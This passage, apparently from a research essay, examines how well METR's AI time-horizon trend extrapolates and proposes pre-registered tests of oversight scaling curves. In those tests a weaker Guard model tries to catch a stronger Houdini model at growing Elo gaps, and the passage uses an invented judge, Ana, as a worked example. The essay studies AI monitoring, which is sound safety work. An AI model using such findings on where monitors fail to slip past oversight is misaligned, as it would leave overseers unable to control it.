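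*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend to allow for errors in the human completion times, and finds that doubling times change by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in human times could lengthen or shorten them by a factor of 2.3. The small change in doubling times is reassuring about one source of error, but it doesn't show which period's trend will continue. The reanalysis also couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

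Equal proportional increases in human task time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of 60 minutes. Part of the fast growth in horizons since 2024 may therefore reflect easier gains rather than faster progress. When minutes of judging are converted to Elo points, Elo could similarly change little over some ranges of judging time.

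Changes in how companies train models can also change a trend. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company can expand a small part of its budget much faster than the whole. But by October 2026, Anthropic's models were still improving faster than before. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in developing new models, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger.

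Some forecasts from fitted trends have been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee describes software forecasts that seemed much too conservative only a month after they were made. At the time, the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR could therefore no longer use those tasks to check the trend's longer predictions.

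The trend for silent reasoning may have failed even sooner. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that GPT-6 Astra had already reached between 8 minutes and an hour. That range would put the model ahead of the forecast, but it depends on the imaginary benchmarks. The median horizon across the 16 benchmarks that gave usable estimates was 2 to 3 minutes, similar to the 3 minutes estimated for GPT-5.5. So it is hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong by years or still on track.

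Extrapolations can also be too optimistic about what AI will do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's trend greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He cites internal OpenAI data, in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can score, but real work often has no clear test of success.

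METR has since broadened its tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers but lagged on the others. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In nested oversight, an AI overseer needs good judgment where no program can check the answer, so its skill may not rise as fast as a trend in coding suggests.

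METR chose not to fit an S-shaped curve to its time horizons, partly because such a curve looks like exponential growth at first. Until growth slows, tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where the curve will level off. An oversight curve fitted before its plateau has the same problem.

### A test that researchers can run now

Researchers can measure how badly an oversight curve extrapolates by fitting it to small gaps and using it to predict results at larger gaps that they can still check. The data from the oversight games already allow a simple version of this test. Of the 91 pairings where Houdini is more able than the Guard, 72 have a gap of 150 points or less. Researchers could fit the ratings without the other 19 pairings, then compare the Guard's predicted success in each with the actual result.

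That version is too easy, because every model still appears in the data used for the fit. It mainly tests whether the Elo formula can predict results against distant opponents from results against nearby ones. A harder version leaves out the four highest-rated models altogether. The other ten have ratings from 1103 to 1255, a range of 152 points. Researchers would fit the Guard and Houdini lines to these ten, extend the Houdini line to the four missing models, and predict how often each of the ten Guards beats them. The widest gap would again be 274 points, 1.8 times the range used for the fit.

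With newer models, researchers could also test the 400-point predictions. Guards from the original games could play the current leaders, with general ratings for all models taken from one day's leaderboard. Engels and colleagues published success rates for the best number of steps, so researchers should compare results from a single game with the rate those lines predict for one step. The games should also include newer Guards, because the predictions for nested oversight depend on whether the Guard line continues too.

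These tests need more games than the original study used for some pairings, such as the 50 it ran for each pair in Wargames. If the true success rate is 9%, chance would typically move the result of 50 games by about 4 percentage points. That sample could only just distinguish a decline that continues (9% at a 400-point gap) from one that has stopped (17%). With 200 games, the typical error falls to 2 percentage points.

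A time–accuracy curve allows the same kind of test, with short time limits standing in for large gaps. Ana, the invented judge, scores 79%, 88% and 92% with two, four and eight minutes. An experimenter who assumes that each doubling of time adds the same number of percentage points would fit a gain of 6.5 points per doubling and predict 67% at 30 seconds, but Ana scores 55%. The 12-point error shows that the formula is wrong, even though it fits her scores at the three longer limits to within 2 points. Wickelgren's equation would pass this test because it was used to generate Ana's scores, but real judges might not follow it.

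The researchers should publish the formula, the predictions and their error measure before they see the new results. Otherwise, they could try several curves and report the one that happened to fit. They should report errors in Elo points as well as percentages, because large errors near zero look small in percentages. If a curve predicts 0.3% and the Guard wins 3%, the difference is less than 3 percentage points but about 400 Elo points. They should also publish the results of simple alternatives, such as assuming that success stays the same beyond the widest gap used in the fit. If the fitted curve doesn't predict better than that assumption at gaps of 274 or 400 points, we have little reason to trust it at 1,000.
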